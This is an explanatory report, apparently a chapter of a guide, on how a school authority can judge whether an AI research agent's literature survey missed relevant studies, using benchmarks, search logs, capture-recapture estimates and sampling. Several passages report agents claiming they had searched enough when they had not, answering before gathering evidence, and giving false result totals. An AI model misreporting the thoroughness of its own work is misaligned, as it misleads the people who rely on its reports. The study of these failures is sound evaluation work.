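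where the bars count the items in a set. Mistakes in *G* pass straight into the score. If the school authority's key lacks a trial, a report that also lacks it loses nothing. If the key contains a study of laptops, a report that sensibly ignores it loses a mark.

Benchmarks take their answer keys from closed lists, facts that a good answer should contain, or experts' reference lists. Closed lists make the most reliable keys, but few research questions have one.

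### Closed lists

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 requests in 17 fields, each with an exact set of correct answers. One request asks for every country with a population between one and two million, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, using World Bank data from 2023. Naming the source and the year fixes which countries belong on the list. Three reviewers researched each request without seeing the answer key. When a reviewer's answer differed from the key, the team corrected the key, overruled the reviewer or dropped the request as ambiguous.

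An LLM judge matches the agent's items with those in the key, allowing for differences in wording. A program then calculates precision (*P*), recall (*R*, here the same as coverage) and their combination, F1, for each request, and averages the results over all requests. If the key has four countries and the agent lists five, three of them correct, then *P* is 60%, *R* is 75% and F1 is 67%. Listing every country in the world would raise recall to 100% but bring F1 close to zero.

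Gupta and colleagues also sort the answers into four classes. The table gives their results from late 2025, followed by two that Anthropic published in a June 2026 system card, the document that accompanies a new model. The column for missing items is 100% minus the other three classes.

| System | Exactly right | Complete, with wrong extras | Some items missing | Nothing right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
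| Google's research agent | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 8.1% | 12.6% | 14.1% | 79.0% |
| OpenAI's research agent, running on o3 | 44.2% | 11.7% | 23.9% | 20.1% | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 4.3% | 7.0% | 3.9% | 93.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87.0% | 3.8% | 6.0% | 3.2% | 94.2% |

Google's agent had an average F1 of 81.9%, but its results varied widely between requests. It returned a perfect list for two in three requests and nothing correct for one in ten. On the remaining 24%, its F1 averaged about 66%, roughly the score for a list with half the right items and no wrong ones.

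The agents stopped too early and also padded their lists. When asked about the punctuality of American airports, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to hold all the data, could not open it, and gave up. Google's agent found the same data, kept looking elsewhere and got part of the answer. Gupta and colleagues give an example of padding in which an agent lists the planets and includes Pluto. Padding harms a careful reader less than omission does, because the reader can strike out Pluto but may not notice that Neptune is missing.

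Running Google's agent eight times on each request, instead of once, raised the share of requests with at least one exactly right list from 67% to 86%. A user benefits only if they can identify the right list without the answer key.

By June 2026 the top scores had passed 90%. Anthropic also gives an F1 of 94.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, which is within the margin of error of the other two Claude scores. Anthropic tested its own models, at maximum effort and with a budget of a million tokens per request, and Google wrote the benchmark on which its own agent came first. The improvement is still too large for favourable settings alone to explain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, reports other search benchmarks but not this one, perhaps because scores had little room left to rise. Mythos 5 still got about one list in eight wrong, however.

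Longer lists are much harder to get exactly right. *DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) asked for tables with an average of 414 items. A typical request is for China's ten fastest-growing makers of electric cars in August 2025, with the price and range of each maker's three best-selling new models. The best system produced a perfect table in only 2.39% of runs. The systems tested are old, but even a system with an independent 99% chance of getting each item right would produce a perfect 414-item table only 1.6% of the time.

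A table can also be about the right subject but contain little of what it should. In the same test, Gemini 2.5 Pro without search tools identified the table's central subject in 74% of runs, but its F1 for individual items was 32%. A user who knows the subject would recognise the table as relevant and could easily assume it is complete.

The authority could ask for a closed list as part of its survey, such as the countries that one named database records as having a national phone ban. For research on whether those bans work, there is no database equivalent to the World Bank's table to check the report against.

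### Nuggets

Even when nobody can list every correct answer, an expert can list facts that a good answer should mention. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is a series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2003 it included questions that ask for a short description, such as who a particular person is. For each question, an assessor used their own research and the competing systems' answers to list "nuggets", short facts that belong in the answer, and marked each one as "vital" or merely "okay".

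Suppose an assessor writes eight nuggets about phone bans and marks five as vital. "A randomised trial in India found higher marks" might be vital, and the name of the university that reported it merely okay. A system's answer is 800 characters long, not counting spaces, and contains three vital nuggets and two okay ones. The score takes four steps:

1. Recall counts only vital nuggets, so *R* = 3/5 = 60%.
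2. Each nugget found, of either sort, earns an allowance of 100 characters. Five nuggets earn 500.
3. The answer is 300 characters over its allowance, so *P* = 1 − 300/800 = 62.5%.
4. The final score is 10*PR* / (9*P* + *R*) = 0.60.

The formula in the last step gives recall much more weight than precision. If the answer had contained all five vital nuggets at the same length, its score would have been about 0.99. The okay nuggets can't raise recall, but they keep a system from losing marks for harmless detail.

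The length allowance works for a paragraph, but a 60-page report has well over 100,000 characters, so finding five nuggets in it would give it a precision below 1%. Newer versions of the method therefore tend to score only recall.

Language models now do much of the assessor's work. In TREC's 2024 evaluation of answers written from retrieved documents, a model drafted nuggets from the relevant documents and labelled them vital or okay. It then marked whether the answer supported each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The automatic scores ranked the systems in much the same order as human assessors' scores did, but agreed less well with them on individual topics, so the method is better suited to comparing systems than to judging one answer.

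A list of nuggets resembles a rubric without style criteria, and it depends just as much on what its author knows. The 2003 assessors reduced this dependence by reading every system's answer before finishing the list. They could then add an obscure fact that only one system had found and mark the others down for omitting it. The list still left out any fact that the assessor and every system had missed.

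### Breadth and depth

A plain count of nuggets can give two very different reports the same score. A report that spends a paragraph each on attainment, sleep, bullying and enforcement and one that covers only attainment, but thoroughly, both score 50% if each contains 20 of 40 nuggets.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, separate the two by arranging the key as a tree:

1. They start from a Wikipedia article and follow its links up to three steps away. They keep 50 links from the first article and at most five from each later one.
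2. Claude Opus 4.8 picks ten of the 50 branches that would fit one research task, and writes a request that avoids naming what is in them.
3. Each link in those branches becomes a criterion, which asks whether the report covers the relationship between the two linked subjects.
4. An LLM judge marks each criterion as satisfied or not, and a program calculates breadth and depth from the verdicts.

The result is 144 requests with 44,102 criteria, or about 306 each.

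The breadth score weights the ten branches equally, so a long branch does not dominate. A report can get partial credit for a branch from its details, even if it omits the general point above them. The depth score is higher when a report follows a chain of related facts. Facts beyond a missing link still count, but for less. The depth score also gives more weight to the branches that a report develops best, so a report that covers a few branches deeply is not penalised heavily for being shallow elsewhere.

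If a chain runs from attainment to randomised trials to the trial in India, a report that describes the Indian trial but never discusses randomised trials in general would get some breadth credit for the attainment branch. Its depth score would be lower because the middle link is missing.

The overall score for a request is the geometric mean, √(breadth × depth), which is lower than the ordinary average when the two differ. A breadth of 80% and a depth of 20% give 40%, while 50% on both gives 50%.

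Claude Opus 5 came first among 16 agents, with 53.1% for breadth, 61.9% for depth and 57.0% overall. Agents with similar overall scores can still differ in breadth and depth. Perplexity's research agent and GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, finished within a point of each other overall, but Perplexity's agent scored 40.0% for breadth and 54.1% for depth, while GLM 5.2 scored 44.6% and 47.1%.

The tree also brings the scores closer to expert opinion. Three experts rated 72 of the reports. Within each request, their overall ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the combined score, compared with 0.60 for a plain count of satisfied criteria.

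The answer key consists of hundreds of Wikipedia links that the request deliberately does not name, and a sensible writer could leave many of them out. A report that scores 57% therefore isn't necessarily missing 43% of what its reader needs.

The score also depends on which model wrote the key. Huang and colleagues had another model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild the trees, requests and criteria for ten cases. All four models in the comparison scored lower with the Kimi-built keys, although the models themselves had not changed. Claude Opus 5 dropped from 56.8% to 40.2%, and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. It still came first, which is some evidence that its lead did not come only from a Claude model having written the original key.

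### Reference lists as answer keys

A published survey lists papers that experts thought worth citing, so researchers can use that list as an answer key instead of writing their own. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models. Each survey had a diagram that sorted its subject into categories, and annotators matched the cited papers to those categories. The resulting answer keys had an average of 53 papers each. Seven research agents then received only the topic of each survey and had to find the papers in its key.

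The best agent, running on o3, found 20.9% of the papers, or about 11 out of 53. The other six found between 3% and 15%. In a later test with a more neutral description of each topic, the best of three newer agents found 25.1%, or about 13 papers. The newer agents improved mainly by listing more papers, and their best F1 was 19.7%, lower than the older o3 agent's 24.4%.

In 119 of the 504 original runs, the agent's list included the survey that the key came from. An agent that opened the survey could have copied its references, so if these runs biased recall at all, they probably raised it.

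The conclusion that research agents miss about three-quarters of the important literature holds only if the experts cited the important literature and little else. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) tested this assumption on 250 computer science papers from June 2025. They compared each paper's reference list with equally long lists selected by automated rankers. An LLM judge rated every listed paper from 0 to 5 for relevance to the citing paper.

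Sahu and colleagues call a reference at least moderately relevant if it scores 3 or more. Only 51% of the human references met that level, compared with 86% and 88% for the two best rankers. Papers that shared an author with the citing paper made up 5.1% of the human references, compared with about 2% for the best rankers.

Self-citation explains little of the gap in relevance. It accounts for a three-percentage-point difference in what the lists contain, while the gap is about 35 points. The judge also gave papers with a shared author an average score of 56 out of 100, slightly above the 51 to 53 it gave the other human references.

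The low scores arise because authors also cite the software, datasets and standard methods they used. The judge gave low marks to citations of PyTorch (a software library), ImageNet (a collection of labelled images) and Adam (a common training method) because the abstracts of those papers have almost nothing to do with the citing paper's topic. These citations are proper, but readers wouldn't expect them in a survey of that topic.

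The comparison was also biased towards the rankers. They chose papers by comparing the citing paper's text with each candidate's title and abstract, and the judge rated relevance by the same kind of similarity, using the same material. The judge was a single model whose ratings no person checked, so the exact figure of 51% deserves little weight.

Even if the finding is only roughly right, it affects how coverage should be measured. Suppose an expert lists 40 papers, of which only 20 are about the topic, and misses ten others that are also about it. An agent finds 16 of the 20 relevant papers on the list, none of the other 20 on the list, and all ten that the expert missed. Its recall is 40% (16/40) measured against the expert's list, but 87% (26/30) measured against all the papers about the topic.

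*TaxoBench* is probably less vulnerable to this fault, because its papers come from surveys and each is placed in a taxonomy of the subject, which would seldom include a software library. Its answer keys can still omit good papers, so a recall of 25% is better read as agreement with one group of experts than as the share of the literature that an agent found.

### Recall and the length of the list

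Sahu and colleagues' pipeline finds more than 80% of the papers that the human authors cited, given a list of 10,000 candidates. The table shows how recall grows with the length of the list for their best ranker. The precision in the last row is estimated from the average of about 37 references per paper.

| Candidates on the list | Recall | Precision | Cited papers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.6% | 16.8% | About 3 |
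| 100 | 22.2% | 8.0% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 51.9% | 1.9% | 19 |
| 10,000 | Over 80% | About 0.3% | About 30 |

All four rows describe the same ranker on the same papers, so a recall figure means very little without the list length. The length also determines whether a person can use the result. At two minutes per abstract, the authority could screen 100 candidates in a little over three hours, but screening 10,000 would take more than 300 hours. Most of the cited papers appear only after the first hundred candidates.

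A long list of candidates can still be a useful intermediate step, because a better ranker might later move a paper from place 6,000 to place 60 but can't recover one that the search missed. Recall at 10,000 therefore measures the share of relevant papers that could reach the report, while recall at 100 is closer to the share a reader would see.

The pipeline also starts with more information than the authority could supply, because it reads an entire finished paper and searches for what that paper should cite. Two other systems that received only the abstract found 28% and 31% of the references within 1,000 candidates, compared with 52% for the pipeline's best ranker. Some of that difference may come from the longer input.

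A more serious concern is that the pipeline may have had access to the answers. It writes search queries, collects the papers they return, and then adds their references, following citations up to three steps away. If the search returned the original paper, the next step would add its entire bibliography, which is the answer key.

Sahu and colleagues removed citations and bibliographies from the text before a model wrote the queries, which prevents the most direct leak. However, their published algorithm has no step that excludes the original paper from the search results. They instruct one of the rankers to give any duplicate of the original paper a score of zero, so they evidently expected one might appear. A zero would keep the paper itself off the final list, but its references would already be in the pool. They don't report how often this happened. Until somebody repeats the test with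 the original papers excluded, we can't rule out that the 80% and the figures for shorter lists from the same pool are too high.

### From an average to one report

OpenAI's agent on o3 has been tested against all three kinds of answer key. It scored an F1 of 66.5% on closed lists and 49.5% on the Wikipedia trees in *DRBench Pro*, and it found 20.9% of the experts' papers in *TaxoBench*. These results don't conflict, because the measures and requests differ, but none of them can be taken as the coverage of the agent's reports in general.

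How much a report covers depends on the search tools as well as the model. In *DRBench Pro*, Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its developer's own web search and 47.9% with a tool that searched a saved copy of Wikipedia, which had an advantage because the answer key also came from Wikipedia. OpenRouter (2026), which sells access to many developers' models, ran DeepSearchQA with different search engines and search limits. Its best accuracy in August was 77.0%, with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports a higher figure for the older Opus 4.8, which got 84.8% of lists exactly right, although the two companies may measure accuracy differently. A user who buys the same model through another product could get more or less coverage than these figures suggest.

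Results also vary by subject. Claude Opus 5 averaged 67.9% on *DRBench Pro*'s requests about software development and 45.2% on those about industry. For education and jobs, the category closest to phone bans, it averaged 62.2% across only six requests, and any of those reports could be well above or below that average.

If the authority's agent has an F1 of 94% on DeepSearchQA, that score measures its performance on other people's questions, nearly all of which had a list of answers that somebody could complete. The score is a good reason to choose that agent over one that scored 60%, but it doesn't show that the survey contains 94% of the relevant studies. To learn whether the 60-page survey omits a 2023 trial, the authority would need an answer key for its own request. It has none, so it can only estimate omissions using other evidence, such as how the agent searched.

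## Judging whether the search was thorough enough

Without an answer key, the authority can still examine how the agent searched. Two of the earlier examples depend entirely on how thorough the search was: the survey that includes nothing by a particular author, and the claim that "no randomised trial has been done in secondary schools".

### Not searched for, not found, does not exist

An agent could write the sentence about trials without looking for any, after looking and finding none, or after establishing that none exist. The wording might be the same in each case, but the evidence needed to support it is different.

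| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The agent did not search for a trial" | A log with no query that could have found one |
| "The agent searched and found none" | A log of the sources and queries, showing that the searches worked |
| "No trial exists" | All of that, and good reason to believe that the sources contain every trial |

To justify the last statement, the agent has to search a named set of sources that is complete for this kind of item, using queries that would have found the item if it were there. It then has the equivalent of the local closed-world statement that let the softbot conclude that a file was not in a folder. Web searches almost never cover a complete set of sources.

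A source can also be complete for the wrong thing. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, write *S*(*q*) for everything a question asks about and *S*(*E*) for everything the evidence covers. If the evidence contains no match, the answer "no" is justified only when the evidence is complete for *S*(*E*) and

*S*(*q*) ⊆ *S*(*E*)

In their example, the question is whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and someone has a list of titles with no match. If the list is the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is still unknown. The same is true if the list is a complete index of the main track, because the paper could be in another track. They can answer "no" only if the list is a complete index of the whole conference.

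By this standard, the missing author is the easier problem. An author's own list of publications may be nearly complete, so the authority could check it for anything the survey should have included. Nobody keeps a similar list of phone-ban trials. Trial registries help, but researchers don't register every trial in education.

Language models often miss the distinction. Min, Edemacu and colleagues gave three small models 5,000 questions, half with evidence that justified answering "no" and half with evidence that did not. Without guidance, the models wrongly answered "no" to 37% (Qwen3.5-9B), 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 76% (Gemma-4-12B) of the questions with inadequate evidence. When the researchers stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, these figures fell to 28%, 12% and 25%. The models did worst when the text only implied that a list was partial. In the main versions of the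 test, no model recognised more than 28% of such lists. Search results are usually lists of this kind, since they rarely come with a warning that they are incomplete. Larger models may do better than the three tested.

Stronger models can have the opposite fault of making open questions sound nearly settled. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* used 40 open research questions. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them unstudied, but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Most of the others described related work as nearly settling the matter. If the authority's report is vague about whether a trial exists, a separate yes-or-no question may get a clearer answer. On sets that mixed studied and open questions, the six systems tested were right 89% to 99% of the time. But a correct "no" may only be a good guess from the papers the model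 happened to retrieve.

### Long searches and thorough searches

The number of searches is the easiest measure of thoroughness to obtain, and probably the least useful. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four agents answer 200 BrowseComp questions using the open web. An LLM judge decided whether each agent had gathered enough facts to answer each question. An agent's judged coverage is the share of questions for which it had.

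Accuracy correlated strongly with judged coverage (*r* = 0.99) but only weakly with the number of tool calls (*r* = 0.12). GLM 5.1 was the most accurate, at 64.0%, with the fewest calls, about 65 per question. Deepseek V4 Pro made the most calls, 81 per question, and reached 61.5%.

Four agents are very few for a correlation. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval around 0.12 runs from about −0.95 to 0.97, so it is consistent with almost any relationship. The interval around 0.99 starts at about 0.6, so the link with coverage is better supported than the lack of a link with effort. Liu, Zhu and colleagues treat both figures as only a rough indication.

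Their larger experiment gives firmer evidence. Six agents answered 830 questions using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, in which people had already marked the ones relevant to each question. On 366 of the questions, some agents retrieved a document sufficient for the answer and others did not. The agents that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

That experiment also suggests why counting searches helps so little. Depending on the agent, 77% to 94% of search steps found no new relevant document. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as those that ended in a correct one, probably because an agent that can't find what it needs keeps looking. A log with 160 queries could therefore come from a careful search or from one that found little of use.

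A BrowseComp question has one short answer, so the agent can stop once it finds that answer. A survey has no such stopping point, and its later searches may be worth more. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes the training of a research agent, reports that scores levelled off at about five tool calls, though some models gained from up to ten. But if the grading criteria leave out obscure studies, an agent gets no credit for the extra searches that find them.

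An agent's decision to stop searching is also weak evidence that it searched enough. In *CAVEAT* (2026), agents shopped on websites that controlled which products appeared first. On the hardest tasks, the best product was deep in 88 pages of results, and GPT-5.6 Sol bought something from the first page in all 50 of its failed runs. Agents often stated that they had searched enough, both when they succeeded and when they failed. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, SeekBench, in which 76.5% of runs ended with trained search agents answering before they had enough evidence.

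Instructions about stopping may not fix this. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that permission to answer without evidence made Qwen3-8B stop searching earlier, regardless of what it had found. The authority is better off testing what the search could find.

### Testing the search with known items

Suppose the authority has a list of relevant studies that it did not give to the agent. It picks 20 at random and looks for each one in the activity log. The log is a better place to look than the report, because the agent may have found a study and then left it out while writing.

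If the search finds a share *R* of all relevant studies, the chance that it finds all 20 is *R*²⁰. This is 5% when *R* is 0.86, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. If all 20 turn up, the authority can therefore be 95% confident that recall is at least 86%. The result depends heavily on the size of the sample:

| Known studies | Found | Recall is at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 19 | 78% |
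| 20 | 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 59 | 95% |

The calculation assumes a random sample of all relevant studies, which the authority could draw only if it already had the complete list. In practice it will know the famous studies, which are also the easiest to find. Suppose there are 100 relevant studies, of which 40 are famous, and the agent finds all 40 famous ones and 30 of the other 60. A test with 20 of the famous studies would show perfect recall, although actual recall is only 70%.

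Two reviews from 2026 tested their own searches in this way. In *GUEST*, Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues (2026) searched a single database, Scopus, for guidelines on using generative AI in literature reviews. Their first search recovered all 13 papers they knew of at that stage, and their second recovered all 18 they knew of by then. If those papers had been random samples of the relevant literature, the results would imply a recall of at least 79% and 85%. But they were papers the team already knew, and the team narrowed the second search with extra terms after it had passed the test. Kitchenham and colleagues reasonably conclude only that the search was good enough to cover the important themes.

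*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) is a review of research on whether language models can replace specialised ones. Rezaee tested a set of search expressions against 169 papers in the review. The expressions matched 145 (85.8%) and missed 24. Rezaee had already revised them to catch papers from the same collection, so they might have matched a smaller share of a fresh sample. An earlier, broader version caught enough papers but returned about 865,000 records, far too many to screen.

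The 24 misses were mostly older papers on neural network design, whose abstracts never mention language models, and papers that don't use the field's usual terms. Such papers were in the review because Rezaee also followed citations from one paper to another. Similarly, an agent that only searched for "phone ban" could easily miss a trial of a "device-free classroom policy".

The authority should therefore include some studies that are hard to find in its test, such as an old one, one in another language, one from a government department and one with unusual vocabulary. Such a sample doesn't give a fair estimate of recall, but a miss shows where the search is weak. The reference list of an existing review is a convenient source of known studies, as long as the agent did not copy its references.

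### Running the same request again

Research agents rarely produce the same list twice. In *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, a guide for life scientists, Romanov and Niederer (2025) asked the research tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for research articles on "decomposition", which means splitting a language model's task into smaller steps, and for a section on its use in the life sciences. They gave each tool the same prompt three times.

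The reports differed markedly in length and even more in their sources. Romanov and Niederer measured the overlap between two reports by dividing the number of papers cited in both by the number cited in either. Between runs of the same tool, the overlap averaged 31% for ChatGPT, 23% for Claude and 9% for Gemini. The nine reports cited 157 papers in total, and only three papers appeared in all nine. The prompt asked for "a number of articles", so some of this variation reflects a choice among suitable papers rather than a failure to find them.

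Search engines also add variation. *DR Tulu* reports that the same query, sent twice within a short time, returned noticeably different results, and that results a week apart differed more. An agent that repeated its queries exactly could therefore miss different studies on each run.

The authority can use this variation to estimate how many relevant studies both runs missed. Suppose one run finds 60 relevant studies and another finds 50, with 30 in common, so together they find 80. The second run found half of the first run's studies (30 of 60). If it also found half of all relevant studies, there are 100 in total, and both runs missed 20.

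Ecologists use the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, to count animals by marking some and seeing how many marked ones they catch later. The calculation is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers found by each run and *m* is the number found by both. The two runs together have an estimated coverage of 80%. For small numbers, statisticians prefer Chapman's version, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which gives 99.4 here.

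With several runs, the authority can use a formula called Chao2, which ecologists use to estimate from several samples how many species live in an area:

*N* = *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

*S* is the number of different studies found, *f*₁ the number that appeared in exactly one run, and *f*₂ the number that appeared in exactly two. If five runs find 90 studies, with 20 appearing once and 10 appearing twice, the estimate is 90 + 400/20 = 110. A variant for a small number of runs, *k*, multiplies the last term by (*k* − 1)/*k*, which gives 106. When many studies turn up in only one run, the search has probably missed others.

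Qi, Qi and Wagh (2026), in *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling*, built similar estimates into a program that looks for makers of semiconductor equipment. One is based on Chao1, a related formula that applies the same idea to counts from a single sample. The program stops when estimated coverage passes a threshold or its budget runs out. Its F1 score was the best of the methods they compared, but was only 0.12. A coverage estimate can help a program decide when to stop, but the program still needs good searches.

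These formulas assume that one run is equally likely to find a study whether or not the other run finds it. That assumption fails for two runs of the same agent because they use the same search engine. Suppose 150 relevant studies exist, but the search engine covers only 100 of them. The table shows what happens if the two runs pick studies independently from those 100, and if both mostly pick the engine's highest-ranked results.

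| | Picked independently | Both favour top results |
|---|---|---|
| Found by each run | 60 and 50 | 60 and 50 |
| Found by both | 30 | 45 |
| Different studies found | 80 | 65 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 67 |
| Estimated coverage | 80% | 97.5% |
| True coverage | 53% | 43% |

In the first column, the method correctly counted the studies in the search engine, which is not what the authority wanted to know. In the second column, the estimate of coverage went up even though the runs found fewer studies.

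Romanov and Niederer's figures show the same problem. ChatGPT cited about 20 papers per run, and the average overlap between its runs implies a total of about 42. Claude cited about 38 per run, and the same calculation gives about 100. Yet the three tools together cited 157 papers. Some of those may not be relevant, but comparing one tool's runs seems mainly to estimate how many papers that tool tends to cite.

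Famous studies have a similar effect, because both runs find them and neither finds the obscure ones. This error doesn't show up in the calculation. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture on an agent's own logs. In one simulation, all the logs of a session tended to be good or bad together, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true number of actions only 19% of the time.

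Other mistakes raise the estimate. If five of the 30 shared studies appear as a preprint in one list and a journal article in the other, and nobody matches them, *m* falls to 25 and the estimated total rises to 120. Irrelevant entries also raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives the exact error when one list is complete and the other contains false entries. If only 40 of the second list's 50 entries are correct, the estimate is 50/40 of the true total, or 25% too high.

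For the second run, a different product with a different search engine provides a better test than the same product. If the products specialise in different kinds of source, their overlap may be too small and the estimated total too high, but that error would at least encourage more searching. With two runs of the same product, the authority can take a low coverage estimate seriously but should put little trust in a high one.

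### Stopping rules from systematic reviews

Medical researchers decide more formally when they have searched enough. In a systematic review, they use a documented search to collect thousands of records from databases, then screen them for relevance. Software can rank the records so that relevant ones tend to come first, and a stopping rule determines when the reviewers can stop screening.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) proposed a rule based on a hypothesis test. Suppose reviewers want to find at least 95% of the relevant records in a pool of 2,000. They have screened the 1,000 highest-ranked records and found 95 relevant ones.

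1. They work out what failure would mean. If recall is below 95%, at least six relevant studies remain among the 1,000 unread records, because 95/101 is 94%.
2. They screen a random sample of the unread records.
3. If the sample contains no relevant study, they calculate how likely that would be if six remained. For a sample of 393, the probability is just under 5%.
4. They can then stop, having rejected at the 5% level the possibility that they missed their target.

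This statistical guarantee covers only the 2,000 records in the pool. If a trial appeared in a journal that none of the databases include, the reviewers could screen every record and still not find it. Losses from searching and screening also combine. Rezaee's search expressions matched 85.8% of the known papers, and the screening rule kept an estimated 93.8% of eligible records. If those losses were independent, the two steps together would keep about 80%.

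Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, argue that recall may be the wrong target because reviewers can often answer their question long before they have found every study. They consider reviews of medical tests, where the question might be whether a test detects at least 75% of the people who have a disease. After each relevant study, their main method updates its estimate of that percentage and the 95% confidence interval, and it stops when the whole interval is above or below 75%.

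The method was tested on 135 results from published reviews. For the question about detection, it reached the same conclusion as the full evidence 92.6% of the time, after reading on average about 26% of the records and finding 41.5% of the relevant studies. An older rule, which stops when new relevant studies become much rarer, read slightly fewer records and agreed with the full evidence 98.1% of the time. The new method was better at continuing the search when the evidence could not settle the question. It chose correctly between stopping and continuing in 80% of cases, compared with 58.5% for the older rule.

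The right stopping rule depends on the claim the authority wants to make. If it only needs to know whether bans raise marks by some minimum amount, it could reasonably stop once the estimate is clear. But it could not then claim that no randomised trial exists, because it might have left more than half of the relevant studies unread. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) bases the choice of rule on the decision the review will inform and the costs to the decision-maker. An authority about to pay for a trial would lose a lot by overlooking an existing one, so it has reason to search for a long time.

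These rules don't transfer directly to a research agent because it has no fixed pool of records. Each new query adds records, and the agent reads only the top few. To create a fixed pool, the authority could have the agent download and screen every result of a written search from two or three named databases. The guarantee would then be meaningful, but only for those databases.

### Reading the activity log

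If the authority has the activity log, it can check which searches lie behind the sentence about trials. Besides the wording of the queries, four details matter most:

| Detail | How it could hide a trial |
|---|---|
| Databases | The agent used only a general search engine, and the trial is in an education database or a trial registry |
| Dates | The agent limited its search to studies before 2022, and the trial ran in 2023 |
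| Languages | Every query was in English, and the only report of the trial is in Spanish |
| Failed pages | The agent found the trial's page, but the website blocked it |

A failed search is easy to overlook because it can look the same as one that found nothing. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying what company agents may do, requires the agent to record a "lookup error" when the lookup did not work and an "empty match" when it worked but found nothing. Only an empty match can be evidence that the information does not exist, and whether it is depends on how much the source covers.

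Repeated queries in a log are also a bad sign. In the larger experiment by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, the least accurate of the six agents repeated its previous query almost exactly in 5.0% of its moves, not counting calls that had failed for technical reasons. None of the others exceeded 1.5%.

A log can also be wrong about the searches it records. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research agent for a historical archive in New York. When the agent searched for documents from 1920, the search tool printed "Found 20 document(s)". The archive had 4,772 from that year, but the tool returned at most 20 and did not mention the limit. Another tool printed "Searched the FULL text" after reading only the first million characters of a document. In one case, it missed a word that first appeared 72 characters after that point.

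Jeffries then compared the original messages with corrected ones that stated the limits. Agents gave a false total for the archive in 62% of their answers with the original wording of the 1920 search and others like it, and in none with the corrected wording. Checking the answers against the log would not have caught the error. Three models that judged 30 false answers about limits and estimates accepted all of them when shown the original messages and rejected all of them when shown the corrected ones. The authority should therefore be suspicious of round numbers of results, such as 10, 20 or 100, which may be limits rather than totals.

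The log may omit some searches. Theodoro points out that security features can show that nobody has altered a log, but not that it is complete. The date of each search also matters, because sources lose records as well as gain them. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) warns that a record's absence today does not show that it was never there.

A log that passes these checks could support the sentence "On 1 December 2026, searches of these three databases in English and Spanish found no randomised trial of a phone ban in secondary schools." The authority can compare that sentence with the log, and it would remain true if somebody later found a trial in a fourth database. The log still does not justify the broader claim that "no randomised trial has been done in secondary schools", which such a trial would disprove.

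## What a user can check in limited time

Checking all 200 claims in the phone-ban survey with AI tools would take about 13 hours, at about four minutes per claim. In *Althea* (2026), a paper on a fact-checking assistant, eight people each had 10 to 15 minutes to check one claim with ordinary web tools. At that rate, checking the survey by hand would take 33 to 50 hours. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examined short reports of 1,500 to 4,000 words and found that a typical one had about 75 citations, which would take about five hours to check at four minutes each.

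Suppose the school authority has four hours to spend on the report. It has to decide which claims to check and what it can conclude from the results about the rest.

### What a random sample shows

The authority numbers its claims from 1 to 200, has a spreadsheet draw 30 at random, and checks those. Suppose it finds no errors. If a share *q* of all the claims were wrong, the probability of drawing 30 correct ones would be

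(1 − *q*)³⁰

which falls to 5% when *q* is 9.5%. The authority can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 9.5%. That still allows some 19 wrong claims in 200. (The formula assumes an endless supply of claims. An exact calculation for 200 gives 17.)

If three of the 30 are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. The survey could therefore contain anywhere from four to 53 wrong claims.

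The table gives the exact limits for samples with no errors:

| Claims checked, none wrong | Time at four minutes each | Wrong claims the survey could still contain (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 minutes | Up to 50 |
| 30 | 2 hours | Up to 17 |
| 60 | 4 hours | Up to 8 |
| 100 | 6 hours 40 minutes | Up to 4 |
| 200 | 13 hours 20 minutes | None |

These limits hold only if the checker catches every error. The specialists in the DeepFact study missed at least 28% of the planted errors, and a checker who did the same would have to raise the 9.5% limit to about 13%. Claims that nobody can settle also widen the range. If the sources for three of the 30 claims are behind paywalls, the authority has to allow for all three being wrong.

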